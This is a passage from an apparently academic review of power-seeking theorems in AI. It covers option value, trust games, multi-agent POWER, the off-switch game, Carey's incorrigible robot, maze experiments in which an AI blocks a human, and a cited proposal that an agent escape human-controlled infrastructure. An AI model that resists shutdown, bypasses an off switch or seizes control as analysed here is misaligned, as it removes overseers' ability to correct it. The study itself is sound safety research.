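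The critic found this absurd, because adding a log that affects nothing else in the environment should not abolish instrumental convergence. The case is also not far-fetched. A deterministic world whose laws can be run backwards already contains a complete log, since its present state determines its past, apart from actions that had identical effects.

Turner accepted the mathematics and agreed that most goals over the logged states favour no particular kind of action. But the original goals, carried over to the new environment, ignore the log. They make the same policies optimal with the same probabilities as before, so the tendency to avoid shutdown returns. Turner argued that the goals people might want to give an agent have this kind of structure. He also thought the log was unlike a real recording device such as a security camera, because it keeps registering the agent's choices after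 the agent is destroyed, when the agent could no longer influence what a camera films.

The critic proposed weighting goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would favour simple goals. Turner doubted that simplicity would have the desired effect, because many simple goals refer to past actions.

Turner's reply seems right about the goals that people would choose, but it relies on a prior over goals, which the theorem was meant to avoid. Once the state includes the log, what we should expect of the agent depends on how likely it is to care about the log, and the theorem cannot determine that. The clock has a milder effect because it gives shutdown only one state per step, so a shut-down agent still has a single path ahead of it.

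### The value of waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have studied the option of waiting, which broke the last condition of Proposition 6.9. This work began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article by Claude Henry from the same year. Fisher (1997) sets out the simplest version of their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

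A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now, later or never. Development is irreversible. The benefit in the second period is B₂(0, θ) if the land is still wild and B₂(1, θ) if it is developed, where θ is uncertain now. If the planner preserves the land and learns θ before deciding again, the expected second-period benefit is the mean of the better choice, E[max]. If the planner has to decide without learning anything, it is only the better of the two means. The difference is the quasi-option value:

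QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

It is never negative, because a planner who knows θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the formula to a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back each year without replanting and might be bred into a commercial crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the habitat and $0.763 billion from preserving it. The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that.

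The OECD explains that uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn must all be present. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on development. If the planner can find out about a region only by building there, they learn nothing by waiting.

A positive quasi-option value does not guarantee that the agent will wait. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already preserved the land, while the investment measure is the net value of preserving it. Fisher had treated the two as equivalent, but the terms he cancels in his derivation match only if the planner would have waited even without the prospect of learning.

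Quasi-option value, like POWER, contains the average of a maximum. POWER averages over goals the agent might have, while quasi-option value fixes the goal and averages over how the world might turn out. Quasi-option value can therefore give an agent whose goal we already know a reason to keep its options open. That reason varies with the goal, and it vanishes if the agent would prefer development whatever θ turned out to be.

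For changes that nobody can list, θ has no distribution to average over. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts instead from choices between menus. The person picks a menu A now and one item from it later. Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. He also assumes that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. With finitely many items, the person then acts as if adding up the best choice under each of several possible future tastes uᵢ:

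V(A) = Σᵢ max over x in A of uᵢ(x)

Kreps later reinterpreted this as a model of unforeseen contingencies, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) point out in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. The person need not be able to describe what might happen, because the list of tastes takes the place of that description. Nehring (1999) also connects a preference for flexibility with unforeseen contingencies that people anticipate in a general way.

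Of these models, this one comes closest to representing change that nobody can foresee, but it does not show that an agent ought to keep its options open. Kreps assumes that larger menus are never worse. Dekel and colleagues drop that assumption and allow the agent to prefer commitment in some contingencies, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no cake. The items on the menus are also known from the start, so the model does not cover new ones.

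### When learning encourages commitment

The irreversibility effect is economists' term for the tendency to keep more options open when better information is on its way. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that this effect can fail. It compares two agents with the same initial uncertainty, one of whom will receive a more informative signal before making a second decision.

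The effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. If the agent with the poorer signal avoids the irreversible option, so does the agent with the better signal. The effect also holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave over any fraction of some farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land the planner paves at first.

Epstein considers a different case, in which a consumer divides wealth between three periods and will learn something about the return on later savings. Consumption is the irreversible choice, because spent wealth is gone. Better information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also makes the consumer better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more now. Better information increases saving if the consumer's relative risk aversion, α, is below 1, reduces it if α is above 1, and makes no difference if α is exactly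 1.

The general test uses J(x, ξ), the best expected utility the agent can achieve after a first choice x when its beliefs are ξ. Better information never lowers x if the derivative of J with respect to x is convex in ξ, and never raises x if the derivative is concave in ξ. If the derivative is neither, the result depends on the signals. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails for agents who are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

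These results apply differently to avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, which the power-seeking literature usually groups together. Shutdown is all-or-nothing and irreversible, so the prospect of learning gives an agent a reason to avoid it. Gathering resources is a matter of degree and looks more like saving. A cautious agent that expects to learn a good deal might gather less.

### An illustration: options that may not last

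None of this accounts for options that disappear. The following example is illustrative and does not come from the literature. An agent chooses between two branches before the rules change. One branch contains a single outcome that is certain to survive the change. The other contains two outcomes, each of which survives with probability p, independently of the other. After the change, the agent sees which of the two have survived and takes the better one. Each outcome's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, which the agent knows from the start, but an outcome that does not survive is worth 0.

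The durable branch is worth 1/2 on average. In the flexible branch, both outcomes survive with probability p², and the better of them is worth 2/3 on average. Exactly one survives with probability 2p(1−p), and it is worth 1/2 on average. The total is

(2/3)p² + (1/2) × 2p(1−p) = p − p²/3

This exceeds 1/2 only if p is greater than about 0.634. The same threshold applies to the share of goals, because the durable reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below the flexible branch's expected reward is also p − p²/3. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, p falls below the threshold after nine steps.

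If the agent had to commit to one of the two outcomes before the change, the flexible branch would be worth 2p/3, and the threshold would rise to 0.75. The value lost by committing early, p(1−p)/3, is the average quasi-option value, and it peaks at p = 1/2. The threshold is also 0.75 if the two outcomes either both survive or both disappear, because seeing the change then doesn't help the agent choose between them.

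Having more options can make up for each one being less likely to survive. With ten outcomes, the threshold survival probability is about 0.15 if they survive independently and 0.55 if they all survive or disappear together.

The kind of proof that Turner and colleagues use fails much earlier, as soon as p is below 1, because nothing in the flexible branch is then certain and it no longer contains a copy of the durable one. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the flexible branch is better in two of the three arrangements for any p above 0. If two outcomes have a reward of 1 and the third has 0, the durable branch is better in two of the three arrangements for any p below 1. Neither branch has a majority in every orbit, so any statement about "most" goals needs a distribution over goals.

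### General resources and stored advantage

By the same reasoning, money and fuel are worth more to an agent that does not yet know which rules it will face, because they are useful under many different rules, provided the agent can wait to spend them until it finds out. The OECD, by contrast, gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment that owners cannot readily convert to other uses. A new fishing rule can leave such boats nearly worthless.

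The risk of a rule change also shortens the time over which a stored advantage is useful. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a resource that yields 1 at every step forever is worth 100. If there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that a change of rules destroys it, it is worth about 17, as if γ were 0.94. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about gathering resources concerns agents with γ close to 1, but in a changing world even such an agent may have little reason to accumulate resources that are unlikely to last. A cheap lunch in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense has a similar weakness, because the later steps of the plan must still yield a benefit when the agent reaches them.

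Acquiring a resource can be an irreversible commitment. A company that builds a power station gains capacity but gives up cash it could have used for something else. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms cannot recover most investment spending but can delay it while they wait for information. He therefore stresses the importance of stability and credibility to a government that wants to encourage investment. Unpredictable rules thus favour holding general resources over turning them into specialised ones, even if the specialised ones would give the agent more control under the present rules.

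An agent that can influence whether the rules change has a reason to keep them in place if its advantages depend on them, while an agent without such advantages may prefer to change them. Either agent would achieve its goal at least as well if it could decide whether the change happens, as long as gaining that control didn't set back its goal.

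## Environments that contain other adaptive agents

The single-agent model has only one place to put other people, which is the transition function. Suppose someone else chooses an action b at each step, and T(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of the next state. If that person follows a fixed rule σ, a modeller can average over it:

T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s, a) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The result is an ordinary MDP. It can include a guard who reacts to the agent's last action, and even a rival who learns from the agent's past behaviour, as long as the state records that behaviour.

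The averaging fails when others respond to the agent's policy, which includes what it would do in situations that may never arise. For example, a lender may consider what a borrower would do if repayment became inconvenient, and a company may test a system in simulation before releasing it to customers. The others' rule σ_π then depends on the policy π, so each policy has its own transition function T_π. The theorems, however, take the options F(s) from a single transition function that is the same for every policy. Recording the policy in the state might restore a single transition function, but it would put the agent inside its environment, which the theorems also rule out.

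### When an extra option does harm

A small trust game shows how an agent can do better with fewer options when another agent responds to them. A partner decides whether to invest with the agent. If the partner does not invest, each gets 1. If the partner invests, the agent can share, which gives each 2, or take everything, which gives the agent 3 and the partner 0. An agent that wants money will take everything. The partner predicts this and does not invest, so the agent gets 1. If the option to take everything is removed beforehand, the partner invests and the agent gets 2.

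The single-agent argument has two steps. Giving an agent more actions doesn't remove any outcome it could already reach, and adding outcomes to a set can't make the best one worse. The second step is still true here, but the first is false. An agent that can only "share" reaches the shared outcome. If it can also "take", it can no longer reach that outcome, only the one without investment.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids this problem by assumption. In Tarsney's decision trees, every event outside the agent's control has a predetermined probability, and the agent ranks each subtree independently of the rest of the tree. That ranking is correct once the partner has invested, since 3 is more than 2, but not one move earlier, because the partner's decision depends on later parts of the tree.

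An extra action can leave an agent worse off for most goals when another agent responds to it. Suppose a partner's investment would make two ways of sharing possible, but the partner is cautious, cannot see the agent's goal, and refuses to invest whenever the agent is able to "take". An agent without "take" gets whichever way of sharing it prefers, while an agent with "take" never receives investment. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally common, two thirds of goals do better without "take". The swap argument still works for outcomes, but it now favours the agent with fewer actions.

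The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a negotiation can gain by binding itself. One of his examples is a corporation's "right" to be sued, which allows it to borrow and sign contracts. The binding has to be visible and hard to undo. An agent that could quietly restore "take" after the investment would gain nothing from giving it up, unless it deceived the partner.

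### Measuring power among several agents

Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to games with several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). Each player i has a type tᵢ, which fixes its goal, and everyone acts at once. Let σ be the list of all the players' strategies and σ₋ᵢ the same list without player i. Then

POWERᵢ(σ) = E over tᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of the expected reward to i, given tᵢ, aᵢ and σ₋ᵢ ]

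In words, it is the average of the best that player i could do if everyone else carried on as they are.

Their theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed total c. The sum of the players' POWER is at least c, and it equals c exactly when the strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others. This holds because each player's POWER is at least that player's expected reward under σ, and the expected rewards add up to c. The two are equal for every player exactly when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

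In a simple game, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first already gets 1 and the second could get 1 by switching, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, each can expect 1/2 whatever they do, and the sum falls to 1. Stavrianos and Turner use "power-scarcity" for the general idea that as agents get better at a game, they make fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and one player's gain in power tends to be another's loss.

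The theorem covers only constant-sum games, which assume complete conflict, so it doesn't show whether agents with unrelated goals will come into conflict. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, starts from the broader claim that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable, but the constant-sum result proves only the extreme case. The definition of POWER also misses the harm in the trust game, because it holds the other players' strategies σ₋ᵢ fixed, and against fixed opponents an extra action can never lower the maximum payoff a player can get. Measuring the harm would require finding a new equilibrium after adding "take" and comparing POWER at the old and new equilibria. Many games have several equilibria, so the comparison may have no single answer.

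Power can also matter where there is no conflict. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents trained together on a shared task can come to depend so heavily on one member that its failure ruins the result for all of them. They propose penalising this concentration of power during training. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and makes human power the AI's objective, computed from a model of the world that includes the other agents. It claims only that this might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly.

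Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), of the company Gladstone AI, ran the most detailed experiments. In *Instrumental convergence*, they placed a "human" agent H and an "AI" agent A in a maze of 31 cells. They first trained H to act optimally for many different reward functions while A moved at random. They then froze H's policies and trained A against them, also for many reward functions, which were statistically independent of H's. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed while it learns. Finally, they measured both agents' POWER for every pair of positions.

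The table gives the correlation between H's POWER and A's POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative number means positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | Agents may share a cell (961 pairs) | Agents may not share a cell (930 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, a pattern that Harris and simonsdsuo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Forbidding the agents to share a cell weakened the conflict between the short-sighted pair, because they had a common interest in keeping out of each other's way, but strengthened it between the far-sighted pair. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from blocking the exit. In runs with unpublished data, signs of this blocking tactic appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ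 = 0.9.

The left-hand column is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. A reward function in these experiments assigns a separate random number to each *pair* of positions, so whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards. Each agent's rewards therefore depend arbitrarily on where the other stands. If they depended only on the agent's own cell, and the agents could share cells, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. The corridor is better evidence of competition because one agent physically restricts the other there.

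H also never responds to A. H's policy is frozen, so A faces it as another fixed rule of the environment, and nothing like the partner's refusal to invest can happen. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, and they suggest testing other reward distributions because real rewards are sparser than uniform ones.

### Overseers with a switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent whose overseer can turn it off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's purpose is to maximise U, but it does not know what U is. It has three choices:

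- act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it (yielding U) or presses the switch (yielding 0).

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and the better of the other two choices is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the difference:

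Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the quasi-option value from environmental economics, with uncertainty about the human's wishes replacing uncertainty about the land's future. It is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The result depends on how the robot models the human. If it treats the human as noise in the environment, a random event that lets the action through with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This never exceeds max(E[U], 0), so the robot has no positive reason to wait. Unlike the partner in the trust game, the human here does not respond to the robot's policy. When waiting does help, it is because the human's choice carries information about the goal.

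Human overseers make mistakes. Suppose U is +1 with probability p, greater than 1/2, and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong call with probability e. Waiting has an expected value of p(1−e) − (1−p)e, or p − e, while acting at once has an expected value of 2p − 1. The robot waits only if e < 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. For example, a robot that is 95 per cent sure that U is +1 will act without waiting for a human who errs more than 5 per cent of the time.

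Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. In the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, the second term is larger, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

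A designer could strengthen deference by making the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

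*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives a human and an AI assistant each some information that the other lacks, and finds that in optimal play the AI will sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. A human who cannot see what the AI sees will sometimes press the switch when it would be better not to. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less, although it never lowers their expected shared payoff. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning agent of this kind obeys shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

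Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that all this assumes the robot has the right beliefs about what it is uncertain of. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The robot does not know which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot think the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot always takes the risky action. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases and never gets more than 2 in the rest, so the game's expected value is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

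Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot treats an order to shut down as evidence about which value is correct, but it thinks it should carry on under either value. In terms of the rule above, its 1 − p is zero, so it will ignore any human it thinks could make a mistake. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can secure an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the point where the switch works, the faulty robot does so, and the expected value is negative again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably fix this. A large reward makes the working robot shut down too, and a reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings some small benefit.

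Carey's objection limits where the theorem applies but does not refute it. A robot defers only on matters where it assigns some probability to being wrong, but an off switch is most needed when the designers have overlooked something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly anticipate this when they warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Carey would prefer a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

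### Do rivals make power more attractive?

An agent has more reason to take a useful resource early when it has rivals, because they may take it first. An agent alone in its environment could leave the resource and come back for it later.

Fear of being stopped can have the same effect. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop in which humans prepare to shut an agent down because they suspect it has reason to seize control, and the agent, anticipating this, has reason to avoid shutdown. As an invented example, suppose cooperating is worth 2 to the agent if humans leave it running and 0 if they shut it down, while seizing control is worth 1 either way. The agent seizes control if it thinks the chance of shutdown is above one half. If humans shut down any agent they expect to seize control, then expecting cooperation and expecting conflict are both self-fulfilling,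 even though the agent's goal is the same in each case. Schelling analysed a similar spiral between armed states, each of which might attack only because it fears that the other will. The 2026 paper suggests that an agent could escape the loop by moving industry off Earth, where it would depend less on infrastructure that humans control.

Other agents can also discourage power-seeking through retaliation, trade and reputation. Waser and Hall expect powerful AI systems to behave well for such reasons. Waser argues that cooperation is itself a convergent goal, while Hall appeals to gains from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more from trade than from taking the resources by force or other means. They accept that trade may well be the easier route while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they expect it to take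 what it wants once it is.

The condition is reasonable, but the model understates the disadvantages of force because people in one region cannot refuse to deal with an agent over what it did in another. A modeller could treat a good reputation as a resource that seizure uses up. A "cheap lunch" has to return everything it uses, so seizure would no longer be one, and the theorems would not apply to it.

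If the trust game is repeated, reputation can be enough to make sharing worthwhile. Suppose the partner invests at every step until the agent takes everything, then never invests again. Sharing forever is worth 2/(1−γ). Taking everything at the first step is worth 3 immediately and 1 at every later step, or 3 + γ/(1−γ) in total. Sharing is therefore at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. Turner and colleagues expect far-sighted agents to gather resources at others' expense, but in this game those agents have the most reason to share.

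The result changes if taking gives the agent permanent control, so that it gets 3 at every step without needing a partner. Taking is then worth 3/(1−γ), which is more than the 2/(1−γ) from sharing at every γ, so even a patient agent does better by taking. The risk of retaliation might still deter it. If an attempt to take control succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, the attempt is worth making only when 3q > 2, or when the chance of success is above two in three.

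## Environments with no fixed set of states

Every argument so far starts from a complete list of outcomes. A change of rules might remove some of them, and a wary partner might put others out of reach, but no new ones turn up. In an open-ended environment, outcomes that were not on the list keep turning up. Researchers have tried to define open-endedness precisely, but their definitions cover different cases.

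### Three definitions

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give the simplest definition of open-endedness in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later generate something the observer considers new, which can be an observation, an action, a goal or a whole learning problem. The number of distinct items therefore has no upper limit. Sigaud and colleagues admit that this definition includes trivial cases, such as a program that asks an agent to count to ever higher numbers.

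Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask for more. Their observer watches a sequence of products, such as aircraft designs or scientific papers, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The sequence is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

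- novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so some later item is always harder to predict;
- learnability: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T, so seeing more items always helps.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. The counting program also fails the novelty condition, because an observer who knows the rule can predict every later number without error.

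Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a Go program that trained by playing against itself, as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that they did not expect but could learn from. Yet Go has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, so an environment can meet this definition and still have a complete list of states. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and judged each version of AlphaGo by its results against that strategy, would find nothing new. The novelty may also run out. AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped showing much new behaviour after about a month, and Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

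Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that neither definition asks whether the agent gets better at anything. Theirs covers bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and collects a reward, and its choices do not change the situation it faces next. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an action A must carry to earn ρ on average:

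B_ρ = inf I(θ; A) over all A with expected reward of at least ρ

where I is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time.

A bandit with eight actions fails because identifying one of eight actions takes at most three bits, however long the agent plays. Zhu and Van Roy prove that having infinitely many actions is not enough either. If the actions' average rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the average bit-equivalent after T steps is at most log T, which is about 10 bits after a thousand steps and 20 after a million.

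In their example of success, the agent faces an endless row of switches and can turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six increases the reward. An agent that knew the amounts for the first m switches and turned on only those that increase the reward would get about 0.083m on average, so learning about more switches always raises the reward it can expect. The agent that succeeds in their proof gradually widens the range of switches it considers. The rewards need not grow without limit, since a version where the reward is always 0 or 1 also qualifies. Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with states, the kind the power-seeking theorems concern, to later work.

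### Growth and size

A long list is no obstacle to those theorems. Nobody could write out all the positions in Go, but swapping the rewards of any two of them makes perfect sense, and "most" keeps its meaning. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, draw the same line when they note that closed systems can be complex too, whereas open-ended ones allow true novelty. (A world too large for the agent to model causes trouble of another kind.)

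Growth is also manageable if it follows a known rule, because a modeller can list every future number, or every switch in the row, from the start. An infinite list has a drawback, since comparing two infinite counts doesn't show which branch is better. If two branches each contain infinitely many outcomes with independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, both offer rewards arbitrarily close to 1, so neither is better. But the modeller can still say what the outcomes are and choose a distribution over goals. The theorems become seriously difficult to apply only when the list grows and nobody has a rule for what comes next.

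### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the possibilities one step beyond the present the "adjacent possible". Each step into it brings further possibilities within reach. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that nobody can list these possibilities beforehand. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to an agent with goals. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody could deduce from its use as a paperweight that it cracks coconuts, and its uses have no natural order. Roli and colleagues therefore call the number of uses "indefinite" rather than infinite. They compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks, whose shapes fix every combination in advance. A builder with tape and a cutter can make pieces of any shape,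 so the combinations can no longer be listed in advance.

Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* that we cannot define a probability measure over an object's possible uses, because we cannot list those uses and so have no sample space. In 1265, for example, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection or listed that as a possible use. If they are right, "most goals" has no meaning in such a world, because there is no set of reward functions to count or draw from.

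Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a fine enough physical description would include every use of a screwdriver as some arrangement of particles. They reply that explanations in biology run from the whole organism down to its parts, because selection acts on the whole. This supports their claim that we cannot work out from physical laws alone which organs to expect, but it does not show that no such list of arrangements exists. The list has the same problem as the log of every past action. Most goals over arrangements of particles are ones that nobody would give an agent, so a result about most of them is little evidence about goals such as "open the coconut".

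Their stronger claim, that set theory does not apply to new uses at all, seems to go too far. Demographers can estimate how many people will be born in the next century without being able to name them, and a shopkeeper can give odds that the next customer will ask for something the shop has never stocked. Both can assign a probability to the unlisted possibilities as a group, but they cannot divide it among the individual possibilities, as a count of goals would require.

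Roli and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can discover a new use, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible on ordinary computers. They consider the objection that neural networks find patterns nobody programmed, and reply that those patterns were already implicit in the training data, the algorithm and the evaluation function. This makes their claim very hard to test, since anything a program finds can be called implicit in its set-up. They also say that an AI system's actions never arise from the "historicity of internal organization". A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replied that this phrase just means memory, which language models have in their weights and context. The power-seeking question does not depend on who is right, because even if only organisms could find new uses, people would keep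 finding them and the machine's environment would still grow.

### Where the proofs fail

Adding a ninth state with its own reward to the eight-state world of Turner and colleagues would enlarge an orbit of 40,320 members to 362,880, and a majority in the smaller orbit may not remain a majority in the larger one. The copying condition can also fail. If the left room gains a state that has no match in the right room, the right room no longer contains a copy of the left.

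Any reward for the ninth state fits the original goal equally well, and the theorem gives the modeller no basis for choosing one. Suppose all the old rewards are positive. If the modeller gives each new state a reward of 0, an agent never has a reason to settle in one. If the new states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution as the old ones, they can determine where the agent goes.

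The number of options also depends on how finely the modeller describes outcomes. The single outcome "fruit" becomes three outcomes once somebody distinguishes apples, pears and plums. Fruit then has three chances of being the best available outcome if goals rank the three independently, but still only one if goals assign all fruit the same value. Shutdown can be split into many states in the same way. With a fixed list of states, the modeller chooses the level of detail once. In a growing environment, the level of detail changes while the agent is acting, because many discoveries consist of drawing a new distinction.

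### An illustration: discoveries on one side

This example is illustrative. An agent chooses between a left branch with one outcome and a right branch with two. The rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The right branch is therefore best with probability 2/3. Now suppose that k further outcomes, with rewards from the same distribution, can be discovered only from the left. Two of the 3 + k outcomes are on the right, so the probability that right is best falls to

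2/(3 + k)

One discovery is enough for a tie, and with three the probability is 1/3.

These figures assume that the agent knows every reward when it chooses. An agent might instead know that there are k discoveries on the left, but not what they are worth until it gets there. It would then compare the better outcome on the right with the reward it expects from going left, where it can ignore any discovery that turns out badly. A third agent might not know that there is anything to discover. The table shows how often each agent goes right if rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

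| Outcomes to discover on the left | Knows every reward | Knows only how many there are | Unaware of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 8/15 (about 0.53) | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 16/45 (about 0.36) | 2/3 |

A theorem about the original three outcomes correctly predicts the unaware agent's behaviour for any k, but it is wrong about which branch is better. With three discoveries to be made, the unaware agent goes right for two thirds of goals, although right is best for only one third. An agent that expects discoveries behaves quite differently, so the original three outcomes are a worse guide to the behaviour of agents with more foresight.

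Growth has the opposite effect if the single outcome on the left is shutdown and only a running agent can discover anything. The k new outcomes then belong to the right branch, and the share of goals for which shutdown is best falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + k). As long as the agent can leave unwelcome discoveries alone, growth increases the share of goals for which staying in operation is best. This does not settle which way of staying in operation would be best for most goals.

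### Keeping options and creating them

Going left means giving up two known outcomes to gain new ones. The power-seeking theorems concern agents that keep existing outcomes available, but creating a new option often requires giving some up. For example, an inventor spends savings on a prototype, and a dam that makes a reservoir possible floods a valley where a town might have stood.

Suppose an agent can reach n known outcomes, and an experiment would close off c of them and add k new ones. If all the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, then

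- the experiment is strictly better when the best of the n + k outcomes is new, which has probability k/(n + k);
- holding back is strictly better when the best is one that the experiment would close off, which has probability c/(n + k);
- otherwise the two are equally good.

The experiment helps more goals than it hinders only if it creates more outcomes than it closes off. If there are five known outcomes, and the experiment closes off three and creates one, it helps one goal in six and hinders three in six. An agent with many such experiments worth doing might run down its resources, whereas Turner and colleagues conjecture that it would gather them.

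Some new options appear without anyone choosing to create them. In *Emergence of Organisms*, Roli and Kauffman (2020) imagine a floor-sweeping robot that runs into an obstacle and dents its aluminium body. The dent happens to fit the bumps on the floor near the recharging sockets, so the robot now finds the sockets faster. A robot that took care to preserve its options would probably have avoided the collision.

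### Three repairs

The most direct fix replaces the single MDP with a sequence of them, M₁, M₂, M₃, ..., each containing the states discovered so far. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended reinforcement learning problem in much this way, as a sequence of problems in which an open-ended process keeps generating new observations, actions, transition functions or rewards. Their definition also covers a fixed list of states whose rules keep changing in new ways. The power-seeking theorems can be applied to each MDP in the sequence, but the branch that most goals favor may change from one MDP to the next. For example, the left branch might start with one outcome and the right with two, with each later stage adding two outcomes, first to the left, then to the right, and so on in turn. The right branch's share of goals then goes from 2/3 to 2/5, 4/7 and 4/9. It approaches one half, but the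 majority switches sides at every stage.

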